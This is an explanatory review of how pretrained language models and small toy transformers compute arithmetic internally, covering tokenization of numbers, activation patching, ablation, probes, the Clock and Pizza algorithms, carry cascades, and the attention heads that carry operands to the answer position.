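# How Pretrained Language Models Do Arithmetic Internally

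## Numbers, tokens and the methods for looking inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on a vast collection of ordinary writing, and nobody gives it a procedure for adding. It can add all the same. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave three open models all 10,000 sums of two numbers between 0 and 99. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 98.0 per cent of them correctly, and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, managed 80.5 and 77.2 per cent. (The 8B is a size: eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.)

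Researchers disagree about how a language model gets from "36 + 59 =" to "95". The model might have learned a general procedure, as a child learns column addition, or it might have memorised sums from its training text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that neither explanation is right. Kantamneni and Tegmark hold that the models they studied do run a recognisable algorithm. Both groups work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which parts of a network produce a given behaviour and how. Evaluating their claims requires some knowledge of those parts and of the handful of experiments researchers run on them.

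### From the prompt to the answer

A tokenizer, a fixed program that runs before the network does, cuts the prompt into tokens, the units that the network handles. Spaces aside, Llama-3's tokenizer makes four of "36 + 59 =": 36, +, 59 and =. The network swaps each token for a vector, which in Llama-3-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. From then on every token position holds one such vector, the residual stream, and the layers of the network add to it one after another. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, GPT-J 28. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's notation, slightly simplified, for token position i and layer l:

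h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h is the residual stream, a is what the layer's attention heads add, and m is what its feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), adds. An attention head copies information only from earlier token positions to later ones, so the vector at "36" cannot contain information about 59. The model can first combine the two operands, the numbers that go into the calculation, at "59". It must have computed the answer by the last token, "=", because it makes its prediction there. This token is called the answer position.

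The MLP works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, some 14,000 in each layer of Llama-3-8B. Each neuron computes how strongly the residual stream matches a certain pattern and adds a fixed vector in proportion to the match. The block's output is the sum of all these contributions:

MLP output = Σ (activation of neuron n) × (output vector of neuron n)

Nikankin and colleagues treat the pattern as a key and the vector as a value, as in a lookup table. In arithmetic, the key might be "both operands are odd", and the value might make even answers more likely.

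After the last layer, the model uses the vector at "=" to give every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. To get probabilities, it exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results. If the logit for 95 is 2 higher than the logit for 94, then 95 is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. A run from prompt to scores is called a forward pass, and it produces one token.

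Researchers normally take the most probable token as the answer, which works only if the model continues the prompt with an answer. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) puts "Output ONLY a number" before each sum because GPT-J and Pythia otherwise tend to continue with other text, and the most probable token may be a punctuation mark. Accuracy figures for these models depend somewhat on such details.

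### How tokenizers cut numbers

Llama-3 has a token for every number from 0 to 999. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that GPT-J has one for every number from 0 to 361 and Pythia for every number from 0 to 557, while *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* gives limits of 520 for GPT-J and 530 for Pythia. Spacing probably explains part of the gap, since 361 is the limit for numbers with a space in front, which are separate tokens, and 520 is the limit for numbers without one. The exact limit hardly matters for two-digit sums, which never exceed 198, but it matters for products. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, only 3,023 multiplication problems met the requirement that the product be a single token in all three models.

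Google's Gemma models and Alibaba's Qwen models split numbers into single-digit tokens. The number 100 is three tokens for Gemma and Qwen but one for Llama-3, according to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026). For closed models, Bie, Dick and colleagues used the token counts that the developers' interfaces return. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), they inferred that Claude Opus 4.1 splits numbers into groups of three digits and Gemini 2.5 splits them into single digits.

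How the tokenizer splits numbers changes what the network has to do. For Llama-3, "36" is a single vocabulary entry, so the network has to learn in training that it contains a 3 and a 6 and comes just before 37. But it can produce both digits of the answer to 36 + 59 in one forward pass, by choosing one of a thousand number tokens. Qwen and Gemma receive each digit as a separate token but need two passes for the answer, one for the 9 and one for the 5. The second pass can use the 9 from the first, but the first has to get the tens digit right, including the carry, before the units digit has been produced.

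Interpretability researchers like models whose tokenizers keep a number such as 147 whole, because if such a model handles the digits separately, the separation must happen inside the network. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), which looks for separate pathways for units, tens and hundreds, concentrates on Llama-3 and OLMo 2 for this reason.

Tokenization also seems to affect how a model learns to represent numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares two tokenizers on six-digit addition. When numbers were split into three-digit chunks, the model's number vectors came to encode remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. They encoded none of these remainders when most six-digit numbers were single tokens.

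Numbers above 999 create a further difficulty for models like Llama-3, which split numbers into groups of three digits from the left. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gives the example of 1000000, which Llama-3.1 receives as 100, 000, 0. In 1234 + 567, the tokens would be 123 and 4 for the first number and 567 for the second, so the first token counts tens in one number and units in the other. Bie and colleagues found evidence of this problem in GPT-5, which splits numbers the same way and added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three. Single-digit tokens avoid the uneven groups, and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which they improved arithmetic. But the single-digit models in Bie and colleagues' sample misaligned the operands more often overall, so the question remains open. Those models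 also differ in many ways besides their tokenizers.

### Column addition

School addition goes through the columns from the right. In each column the raw sum is the sum of the two digits before any carry. Adding the carry that comes in gives a total, whose last digit goes into the answer and whose tens, if there are any, go on to the next column as a carry. With digits a and b in column k, counted from the right, and c for the carry:

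raw sum r(k) = a(k) + b(k)

digit out = (r(k) + c(k)) mod 10

carry out c(k+1) = 1 if r(k) + c(k) ≥ 10, otherwise 0

For 36 + 59:

| Column | Digits | Raw sum | Carry in | Total | Digit out | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6, 9 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 3, 5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

A column always produces a carry if its raw sum is 10 or more, and never does if its raw sum is 8 or less. If the raw sum is 9, the column produces a carry only when it receives one from the column on its right. In 36 + 64, the units sum to 10 and the tens have a raw sum of 9, so the carry from the units makes the tens carry too, giving 100. This is called a cascading carry. People add from right to left because carries move in that direction, but a language model writes its answer starting with the leading digit, which may depend on every column to its right.

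### Patching, ablation, faithfulness and probes

Activation patching is a transplant between two runs. Kantamneni and Tegmark start from a clean prompt, say "36 + 59 =", and store the vector at "36" after a certain layer. Then they run a corrupted prompt such as "21 + 59 =", whose answer is 80, put the stored vector in place of the one at "21", and let the run continue. If the logit of 95 climbs, the transplanted vector carried something that the model uses to get 95. The measure is the difference

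LD = logit of 95 with the patch − logit of 95 without it

averaged over 100 pairs of prompts.

Nikankin and colleagues patch in the opposite direction. They run the original sum and insert the activity of one component, an attention head or an MLP, from an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =". A component matters if the patch pushes 95 down or 38 up. Writing P for a probability before the patch and P* for the same probability after it, they score the effect as

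E = ½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(95) − P*(95)) / P*(95) ]

In an invented example, the patch lowers the probability of 95 from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05, so E is ½ × (4 + 2) = 3. The first term divides by the starting probability of the wrong answer, which is usually tiny, so a component can score high without changing the model's output. E ranks components well but is a poor measure of how much each contributes.

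The choice of the second prompt determines what a patch can reveal. For example, "36 + 53 =", which gives 89, has the same tens digits as "36 + 59 =" but no carry. If patching a component from that run changes the answer from 95 to 85, the component transmits the carry but not the units digit. If the answer becomes 99, it transmits the units digit but not the carry. A random second prompt would make these two effects hard to distinguish.

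Ablation removes a component's contribution without adding specific information from elsewhere. In mean ablation, the usual form, the experimenter replaces the component's output with its average over many arithmetic prompts. The average keeps what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a number should come next, but removes what was specific to 36 and 59. If the model still answers 95, either it did not need that component for this sum or another component could do the same job.

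Patching and ablation together yield a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on a task. To test one, Nikankin and colleagues mean-ablate everything outside it and ask how much of the performance survives. They take the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, call this NL, and compute

faithfulness = (NL of the circuit − NL with everything ablated) / (NL of the full model − NL with everything ablated)

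The full model's NL is 1 on any sum it gets right. If, with invented numbers again, NL for "36 + 59 =" were 0.4 with everything ablated and 0.97 with the circuit left working, faithfulness would be 0.57 / 0.6, or 0.95. Their circuit in Llama-3-8B reached 0.96, averaged over the four basic operations. This does not mean that the circuit gets 96 per cent of sums right, because a circuit can score 0.96 on a sum and still put a neighbouring number slightly ahead of the correct answer, and the test used only sums that the full model answers correctly. A faithful circuit shows researchers where to look in the model, but does not by itself explain how the model does arithmetic.

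A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a quantity out of a model's activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for every layer and token position of Llama-3-8B, each choosing among 1,000 possible answers, and tested them on prompts not used in training. The probes could find the answer reliably only at the answer position and from layer 16 on. For "36 + 59 =", a probe would first be able to read 95 reliably about halfway through the network.

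A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that later parts of the network use it. For example, the vector at "36" identifies the number, which determines whether it is a perfect square. A probe might well learn to detect perfect squares, even though adding 59 doesn't require that information. With 4,096 dimensions and only 1,000 numbers, a linear probe can also fit almost any labelling, even a meaningless one, so researchers need to test it on numbers that were absent from its training. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers can intervene on the vector. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the vector at "36" with a short formula, replace the real vector with the one the formula gives, and measure how much of the logit for 95 is recovered. If most of it is, the formula has kept the information the model uses.

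### One pass, written steps and calculators

All of this concerns arithmetic done inside the network, without written intermediate steps. Current systems can avoid doing the whole calculation internally by writing out those steps (a chain of thought, or "reasoning"), so that each forward pass builds on the text from earlier ones, or by passing the problem to a calculator or code.

The difference is large. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested models with reasoning at its lowest and highest settings, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The percentages of exactly correct answers include these:

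| Model | Addition, little or no reasoning | Addition, full reasoning | Multiplication, little or no reasoning | Multiplication, full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6 | 98.4 | 14.2 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 91.0 | 20.6 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6 | 92.4 | 20.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4 | 92.0 | 18.2 | 64.2 |

GPT-5 used about 21 tokens per product in the first condition and 8,749 in the second. Kreitner and colleagues' prompt told the models not to use calculators, but the team could not check what closed models do behind the interface, so they treat those models' scores as upper bounds. Answers this long also take several tokens, and therefore several passes, even when the model writes out no working.

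*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports a purer case, in which a direct answer is about one token long. On multi-step arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B got 0 per cent right when answering directly and 66 per cent with a chain of thought. Qwen-2.5-7B got 2 per cent right directly and 89 per cent with a chain of thought.

Newer small models still struggle to multiply without writing out the steps. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five of them 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one digit up to three by four, with an output limit that allowed little more than the answer. The best, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 60.8 per cent right. The larger Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4 per cent overall and 26.5 per cent on three digits by three. Tests that allow written reasoning do not show whether the largest current systems have the same difficulty.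 *Sketchpad* (2026), for example, tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on exact sums and products in October 2026, with reasoning set high and up to 32,768 output tokens per problem.

A calculator improves accuracy further, if the model uses it. Bie and colleagues tested models on sums up to 100 digits long. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100 per cent for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually wrote a short Python script. It made errors only when it skipped the script or miscopied the result.

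So the failures that interpretability research explains are limits of a single forward pass, and a deployed system may never show them. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, whereas a transformer that writes intermediate tokens can in theory carry out any computation given enough steps, a result that *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) cites in distinguishing the two cases. The failures are also not all limits of the architecture. Bie and colleagues note that basic arithmetic is generally among the tasks that transformers can in theory solve exactly. But training can fail to find a solution that exists. Altabaa and colleagues found theory much more reliable when it predicted that a task would be hard than when it predicted that one would be easy.

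## Small transformers trained only on arithmetic

Researchers understand arithmetic far better in toy models, small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic alone, than in language models. A toy model has only a few layers and uses its weights only for arithmetic. For modular addition, researchers have traced the whole calculation from the input tokens to the logits, and for the addition of long numbers they have traced most of it. These two cases show roughly how much evidence is needed to establish that a network runs a particular algorithm.

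### The Clock algorithm

Addition modulo P keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by P. Modulo 10, that remainder is the units digit, so 6 + 9 and 36 + 59 both give 5. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Each number was one token, and the network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but kept failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

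The network had learned to place the numbers around circles. On each circle, the number a sits at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/P and k is a whole number. Adding P to a moves the point k full turns, back to where it started, so its position depends only on the remainder when a is divided by P. An ordinary clock face is the case P = 12, k = 1, which is why *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the procedure the Clock algorithm.

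To add a and b, the network needs the point at angle w(a + b). It has coordinates rather than angles, but two school identities turn the old coordinates into the new ones:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Everything on the right is a product of coordinates that the network already holds. The attention heads and the MLP compute these products. The network then scores every possible answer c by how close its angle is to that of the sum:

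cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output weights can compute this last step as a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right remainder.

Take 6 + 9 modulo 10 with k = 1, so that each number is 36° further round than the last. Then 6 is at 216°, with coordinates (−0.809, −0.588), and 9 is at 324°, with coordinates (0.809, −0.588). The identities give

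cos = (−0.809)(0.809) − (−0.588)(−0.588) = −1

sin = (−0.588)(0.809) + (−0.809)(−0.588) = 0

The point (−1, 0) is at 180°, which is five steps of 36°, so the answer is 5. But its neighbours 4 and 6 score 0.81, not far behind. A second circle with k = 3, where each step is 108°, separates them better:

| Candidate answer | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
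| 4 or 6 | 0.81 | −0.31 | 0.50 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 or 8 | −0.31 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1 or 9 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The correct answer's lead grows from 0.19 to 1.5. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The evidence for this account is unusually complete. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 were well described by a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95 per cent of the variation in the logits. Nanda and colleagues also found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly raised the loss (the measure of error that training minimises), while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. When they deleted the ten directions through which the neurons affect the logits (a sine and a cosine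 for each frequency), the network did worse than uniform guessing.

They also followed the circuit through training. It formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen sums was still poor. That accuracy jumped later, when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had begun to remove the memorised answers. So for a long time the network contained both a general method and a memorised table, but its accuracy did not show that the method was there.

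*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports a toy model that multiplies modulo 113 by using discrete logarithms to convert the problem into addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a version of the Clock for pretrained models.

### The Pizza algorithm

Networks can also add on a circle with a different method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm. They trained two similar one-layer networks on addition modulo 59. The one with ordinary attention learned the Clock. The other had constant attention weights, which left it without an easy way to multiply a's coordinates by b's, and it learned the Pizza algorithm.

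This network starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle, which requires only an average:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum. Modulo 10, the midpoint of 6 and 9 is (0, −0.588), straight below the centre, and the midpoint of 2 and 3 is (0, 0.951), straight above it. Both pairs sum to 5 modulo 10, so the vertical line corresponds to 5. The points nearest to that line form two opposite slices, hence the name. The network in effect doubles the midpoint's angle to read off the answer, so 270° and 90° both become 180°, the position of 5. Neurons can do this approximately with absolute values, which they compute easily.

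The score for a candidate c is then

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The first factor is a weakness of the Pizza when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. Modulo 10, for example, 6 and 1 are opposite, as are 7 and 2, so both midpoints fall on the centre even though the sums are 7 and 9. With an odd modulus such as 59, no pair is exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still produce weak scores. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one may be close together on another. It got 32.8 per cent of sums right with only one circle left in place and 91.4 per cent with three.

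Both networks arrange the numbers in circles, so Zhong and colleagues couldn't identify the algorithm from the number vectors alone and had to examine the next step. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two operands' vectors, so a small change to either vector should affect the logits in the same way. The similarity of the two effects, where 1 means identical, was 0.99 in the network with constant attention and 0.33 in the other. After the researchers isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula also explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

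The width of the network and the strength of its attention affect which algorithm it learns. Some networks run several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others don't use circles at all. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) seeks a common description at a more abstract level. Such a description may well exist, but particular networks would still implement it differently. So researchers who find circular number features in a pretrained model still have to show what the model does with them.

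### Adding column by column

Modular addition discards the carry, which is the hard part of adding longer numbers. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on sums of two five-digit numbers, with one token per digit. The training data included 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, far too few for the model to solve the task by memorisation.

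The network learned each answer digit semi-independently, and the loss for each digit fell at a different rate. Quirke and Barez mean-ablated the residual stream at every position before "=" and found that the network used nothing computed there. It computed the answer from "=" onwards, one digit per forward pass, starting with the leftmost.

For the thousands digit, three attention heads each gather information about one column:

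- one head finds the sum of the two thousands digits modulo 10;
- another determines whether the hundreds column sums to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less;
- the last determines whether the tens column sums to 10 or more.

The MLP combines the results. Quirke and Barez suggest that it has memorised the right digit for each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, though they did not prove this. Their ablations support the view that each head computes a different part of the sum. On sums with no carries, ablating the head that adds the thousands digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

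This method handles 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one column, but fails on 445 + 555. The thousands digit should be 1, because the units column produces a carry that passes through the tens and hundreds columns, which both sum to 9. The three heads do not attend to the units column, so the model misses the carry and outputs 0 for the thousands digit. Quirke and Barez predicted that such sums would fail and then confirmed it.

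### Settling a cascading carry before the first digit

More training examples of this kind did not cure the one-layer network, but a second layer did. Researchers have since trained 46 small models, each with around 10 million parameters: 16 on addition, 7 on subtraction and 23 on both. Apart from the one-layer original, nearly all had two or three layers. To make difficult cases common, the researchers altered 60 per cent of the training problems, for example by changing digits so that more columns summed to 9. Of the 46 models, 29 got more than 99.99 per cent of problems right. A selection shows how the errors varied:

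| Trained on | Digits | Layers | Wrong additions per million | Wrong subtractions per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5 | 1 | 12,621 | – |
| Addition | 5 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Addition | 10 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Addition | 15 | 2 | 10 | – |
| Subtraction | 10 | 2 | – | 6,672 |
| Both | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 13 | 3 | 399 | 4,164 |

The accurate models can solve 555555555 + 444444448 = 1000000003. The units sum to 13 and produce a carry. Each of the other eight columns sums to 9, so the carry runs through all of them and creates the leading 1, which the model has to write first. If the second number ended in 4, the answer would be 999999999, with every digit different.

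To get the leading digit first, the models sort the columns into three classes by raw sum: "carry" (10 or more), "no carry" (8 or less) and "undecided" (exactly 9). They then combine neighbouring columns. Each pair takes the class of its left column, unless that column is undecided, in which case it takes the class of the right one. In 555555555 + 444444448, the first eight columns from the left are undecided and the units column is a "carry", so the whole row becomes a "carry" and the leading digit is 1. Each of the eight undecided columns then receives a carry, so 9 + 1 leaves a 0 there, and the 13 in the units column leaves a 3.

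In one five-digit model that researchers traced closely, this work begins before "=". Attention heads classify the hundreds column as soon as the second number's hundreds digit arrives, then the tens column at the next token. At the units digit, the model combines tens and units, and at "=" it works out the rest and computes the leading digit. Some of this is redundant, because the model later classifies the tens column again and uses the earlier result only where the two disagree.

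Patching experiments on six- and eight-digit models confirmed that a settled carry reaches the positions where the model outputs the answer and changes the digits there. The search for components found the same basic set of functions in all the accurate models, but different heads performed them, and often several heads performed the same one. The experiments did not establish that any single head identifies the deciding column. The algorithm is therefore well supported, but how the model's components implement it is less completely known than for Nanda and colleagues' network.

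Subtraction has the same structure as addition, with borrows in place of carries. A column borrows if its top digit is smaller than its bottom digit, and doesn't if it is larger. If the digits are equal, the column borrows only when the column to its right does. Models trained on both operations mostly use the same components for both. Typically, a head that computed the sum of two digits in an addition model learns to produce their difference as well, and later parts of the network select the result that fits the operator and the sign of the answer. One model that started from a trained addition network used 40 of its 48 inherited components for subtractions with a positive answer, and still used 42 for addition.

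Even these models learn rules of thumb. In subtraction, the sign of the answer comes before its digits. One model used the first digit of the problem to help predict the sign, since a first number beginning with 8 or 9 is probably the larger of the two. This rule is sometimes wrong, which works against the near-perfect accuracy that training otherwise rewards.

### How small GPTs fail on longer sums

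Researchers tested the models above on numbers of the same length as those in training. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) examines what happens with longer numbers (OOD means out of distribution, or unlike the training data). The smallest network had one layer and a 16-dimensional residual stream. It trained on all 10,000 two-digit sums, written with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056. These sums include every pair of digits with and without an incoming carry, so the training data covered every step that a three-digit sum requires.

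The network got 92.0 per cent of the two-digit sums right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra leading zero on each number, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08 per cent, because the network's rules depended on particular positions in the text. Training it on both layouts raised accuracy on the longer layout to 44.3 per cent but lowered it somewhat on the original. The network still solved none of the genuine three-digit sums that had no carry into the hundreds.

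The next fault was in the hundreds digit of the answer. In two-digit addition, that digit is 1 if the tens column produces a carry and 0 otherwise. The network kept treating it this way on larger sums, so for 241 + 320 it favoured 0 when the digit should be 5. Training examples aimed at this fault reversed the preference, but the same number of extra ordinary examples did not. On sums without a carry into the hundreds, the network now got the top two digits right 68.9 per cent of the time, but only 4.8 per cent of those answers also had both lower digits right.

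Training on the lower digits together with the correct upper ones then raised accuracy to between 54 and 70 per cent, depending on the type of sum, compared with 31 to 42 per cent for networks given an equal amount of other data. In a larger, two-layer model given the same training, almost all the remaining errors among answers with correct top digits were in the tens digit alone. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. A final set of training examples aimed at this error raised accuracy on the hardest sums, those with a four-digit answer, from 66.4 to 82.2 per cent.

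Shintani inferred these stages from outputs, logits and attention patterns, not from a full circuit, and the stages may depend on the tiny networks and the fixed layout. Still, the experiments show that a network can master every step of column addition without learning a procedure that works for numbers with one more column.

### Which findings could carry over to pretrained models

Unlike ordinary pretraining data, the training data for toy models cover the possible sums evenly or favour the difficult ones. The longest carry cascades occur in only about three of every 10,000 random ten-digit additions, and a model trained on ordinary text may not see many of them. Toy problems also all have the same length, with each digit in a fixed position, whereas a language model is trained on numbers of all lengths, often split into tokens of uneven size.

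Training also puts less pressure on a language model to be exact. A toy model can reduce its loss only by getting better at arithmetic, but sums are a small part of what a language model has to predict, and a method that is usually right, or close, brings most of the benefit. A language model also has far more neurons, so it has room for many partial methods, whereas weight decay encourages a small network to use one compact method.

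Some results hold regardless of training. Any network that represents numbers on circles can use the trigonometric identities, and any model that writes the leading digit first must somehow allow for columns that sum to 9. Frontier models also make the kinds of mistake that Shintani's and Quirke and Barez's networks would lead one to expect. Bie and colleagues attribute between 62.9 and 92.4 per cent of these models' addition errors, depending on the model, to misaligned operands or failed carries, though similar errors can have different causes.

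Direct evidence on carrying is limited. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that the first layer of two-layer toy models mostly adds digits, while the second determines where carries go and applies them. He reports "suggestive evidence" of the same arrangement in three 7-billion-parameter language models.

Researchers need separate evidence for these algorithms in each pretrained model. A circle of period 10 can supply the 5 in 95 but not the 9, so a Clock for ordinary addition needs other components. Clear circles don't prove that a model uses the Clock, since Zhong and colleagues' networks show that another method is also compatible with them. Good accuracy doesn't prove that a model uses the three-way carry rule either, because a model can get most sums right by checking only one or two columns. To show that a language model uses one of these algorithms,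 researchers have to intervene on the angle for the Clock or on the settled carry for the carry rule.

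## How the operands and the operator reach the answer position

In "36 + 59 =", the vector at "=" initially contains no information about 36 or 59. The model can compute 95 there only after attention heads copy in the operands and the operator. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) traced how this information moves, mainly in GPT-J, in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models using Causal Mediation Analysis*. They patched activations between problems with different answers and scored each component with E, the measure that Nikankin and colleagues later adopted.

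Stolfo and colleagues found that attention carries the relevant information to the last token, where MLPs generate the result. Later work on other models supports this general account and identifies which heads carry the information and in which layers.

### Operand heads and operator heads

Llama-3-8B has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers. Researchers usually number both from zero, so L16H21 is head 21 of layer 16. Nikankin and colleagues needed only six of these 1,024 heads each for their addition, subtraction and division circuits, but 20 for multiplication. Three heads appear in all four circuits. L16H21 attends from "=" to the first operand, L2H2 to the operator and L15H13 to the second operand.

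By layer 15, earlier heads could have copied 36 into the vector at "59", and the model might even have started the sum there. To check, Nikankin and colleagues blocked all earlier attention into the position that each head copies from. For L15H13, the vector at "59" then received nothing from "36" or "+". The circuit performed as well as before, so each head needs to deliver only what the model can work out from a single token.

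The first layer's MLP adds information about each number to the token's embedding. One neuron responds to numbers above 100, another to numbers ending in 8, and another to numbers near 17 or 170. About 1 per cent of that layer's neurons are enough for the circuit to work.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, found similar heads in LLaMA2-7B, an older Meta model of the same shape. They patched each head with its output on a similar sentence that contained no calculation, such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to" in place of "42 plus 34 is equal to". Fewer than 5 per cent of the heads had a clear effect, and most of these were in layers 12 to 17. Patching L12H22 alone lowered the correct answer's logit by 14.0 per cent. L12H22 and L13H11 attend mainly to the operands, while L14H2 and L11H8 attend to signs and words such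 as "+" and "plus".

Both sentences contain 42 and 34, so this patch shows that a head responds to the request for a calculation, not that it carries particular numbers. The evidence for the second claim is indirect. It consists of the attention patterns and the fact that the vectors entering the MLPs come to resemble the operand tokens in layers 12 to 17. But the heads clearly matter. Mean-ablating them cut accuracy by around 70 per cent, whereas ablating randomly chosen heads changed it by no more than about 2 per cent. On SVAMP, a set of school word problems, accuracy fell from 34.7 to 11.8 per cent. (Zhang and colleagues also improved the model's mathematics by training only 32 of its heads.)

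### How little communication is enough

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) asked how much of this information transfer between tokens a model needs. They used sums of three numbers, such as "36 + 59 + 4 =", which Llama-3-8B gets right 99.4 per cent of the time.

They began by delaying communication. After a chosen number of layers, they replaced the vector at every token with an average:

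new vector at "59" = mean of the vectors at "59" over prompts with 59 in the same place and the same operators, but other numbers chosen at random

The average retains 59 and its place as the middle number of a three-number addition, but nothing about 36. Accuracy held up when the tokens were represented by such averages through the first 15 layers (0 to 14), but collapsed when this continued for one more layer.

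Next, in the layers that followed, they let every token except the last attend only to itself and to the marker at the start of the text, which many heads attend to by default. (Blocking attention to that marker ruins performance.) This restriction did not hurt performance, so in those layers the earlier tokens have to send information but don't need to receive any. Finally, Mamidanna and colleagues let the last token attend to the others in only two layers, 15 and 16, after which it had to complete the calculation without attending to them. With all these restrictions, the model still solved 99.5 per cent of the sums that the full model gets right.

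A person would probably add 36 and 59 first, remember 95, and then add 4. A transformer could similarly store 95 at the token "59" and add 4 in a later layer. The stripped-down model cannot do this, because "59" never receives information about 36. The full model might still compute running totals at "59", but they aren't necessary.

The experiment cannot show when information about the operator reaches the last token. The averages come from prompts with the same operators, so they preserve any information about "+" that is already there. L2H2 may well move this information in layer 2, long before information about the operands arrives.

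The same two-layer window works less well for some other calculations. In this table, "kept" is the percentage of the full model's correct answers that survive:

| Calculation | Llama-3-8B: accuracy | Llama-3-8B: kept | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| A + B − C | 93.2 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 97.4 |
| A − B + C | 29.6 | 31.2 | 97.7 | 96.7 |
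| A − B − C | 74.8 | 99.5 | 95.6 | 98.3 |
| A + B | 96.2 | 85.4 | 95.3 | 77.1 |
| A − B | 89.9 | 98.7 | 51.8 | 88.9 |
| A × B | 93.7 | 71.0 | 73.7 | 50.3 |
| A ÷ B | 96.6 | 88.7 | 81.4 | 77.9 |

Both stripped-down models lose much of their accuracy on multiplication. Of the 20 heads in Nikankin and colleagues' multiplication circuit, only six are in layers 15 and 16, and five are in later layers, where the last token in the stripped-down model can no longer get information from other tokens. Llama-3-8B's weak result on A − B + C is probably because even the full model gets less than a third of these problems right. Llama-3.1-8B solves them reliably and keeps nearly all of its accuracy when stripped down.

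To test whether the two layers are also necessary, Mamidanna and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to the other tokens in one layer at a time, leaving the rest of Llama-3-8B intact. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop in performance on every type of calculation, and blocking layer 16 did so on all but two. Layer 13 also mattered for A − B + C and A − B − C. This is odd because the stripped-down model handles A − B − C very well without any transfer in that layer, and the team did not explain it.

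The stripped-down model still got 95.5 per cent of the three-number additions right with only five of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 left. The five include L16H21 and L15H13, which again attend to the first and second numbers, and L15H3, which attends to the third.

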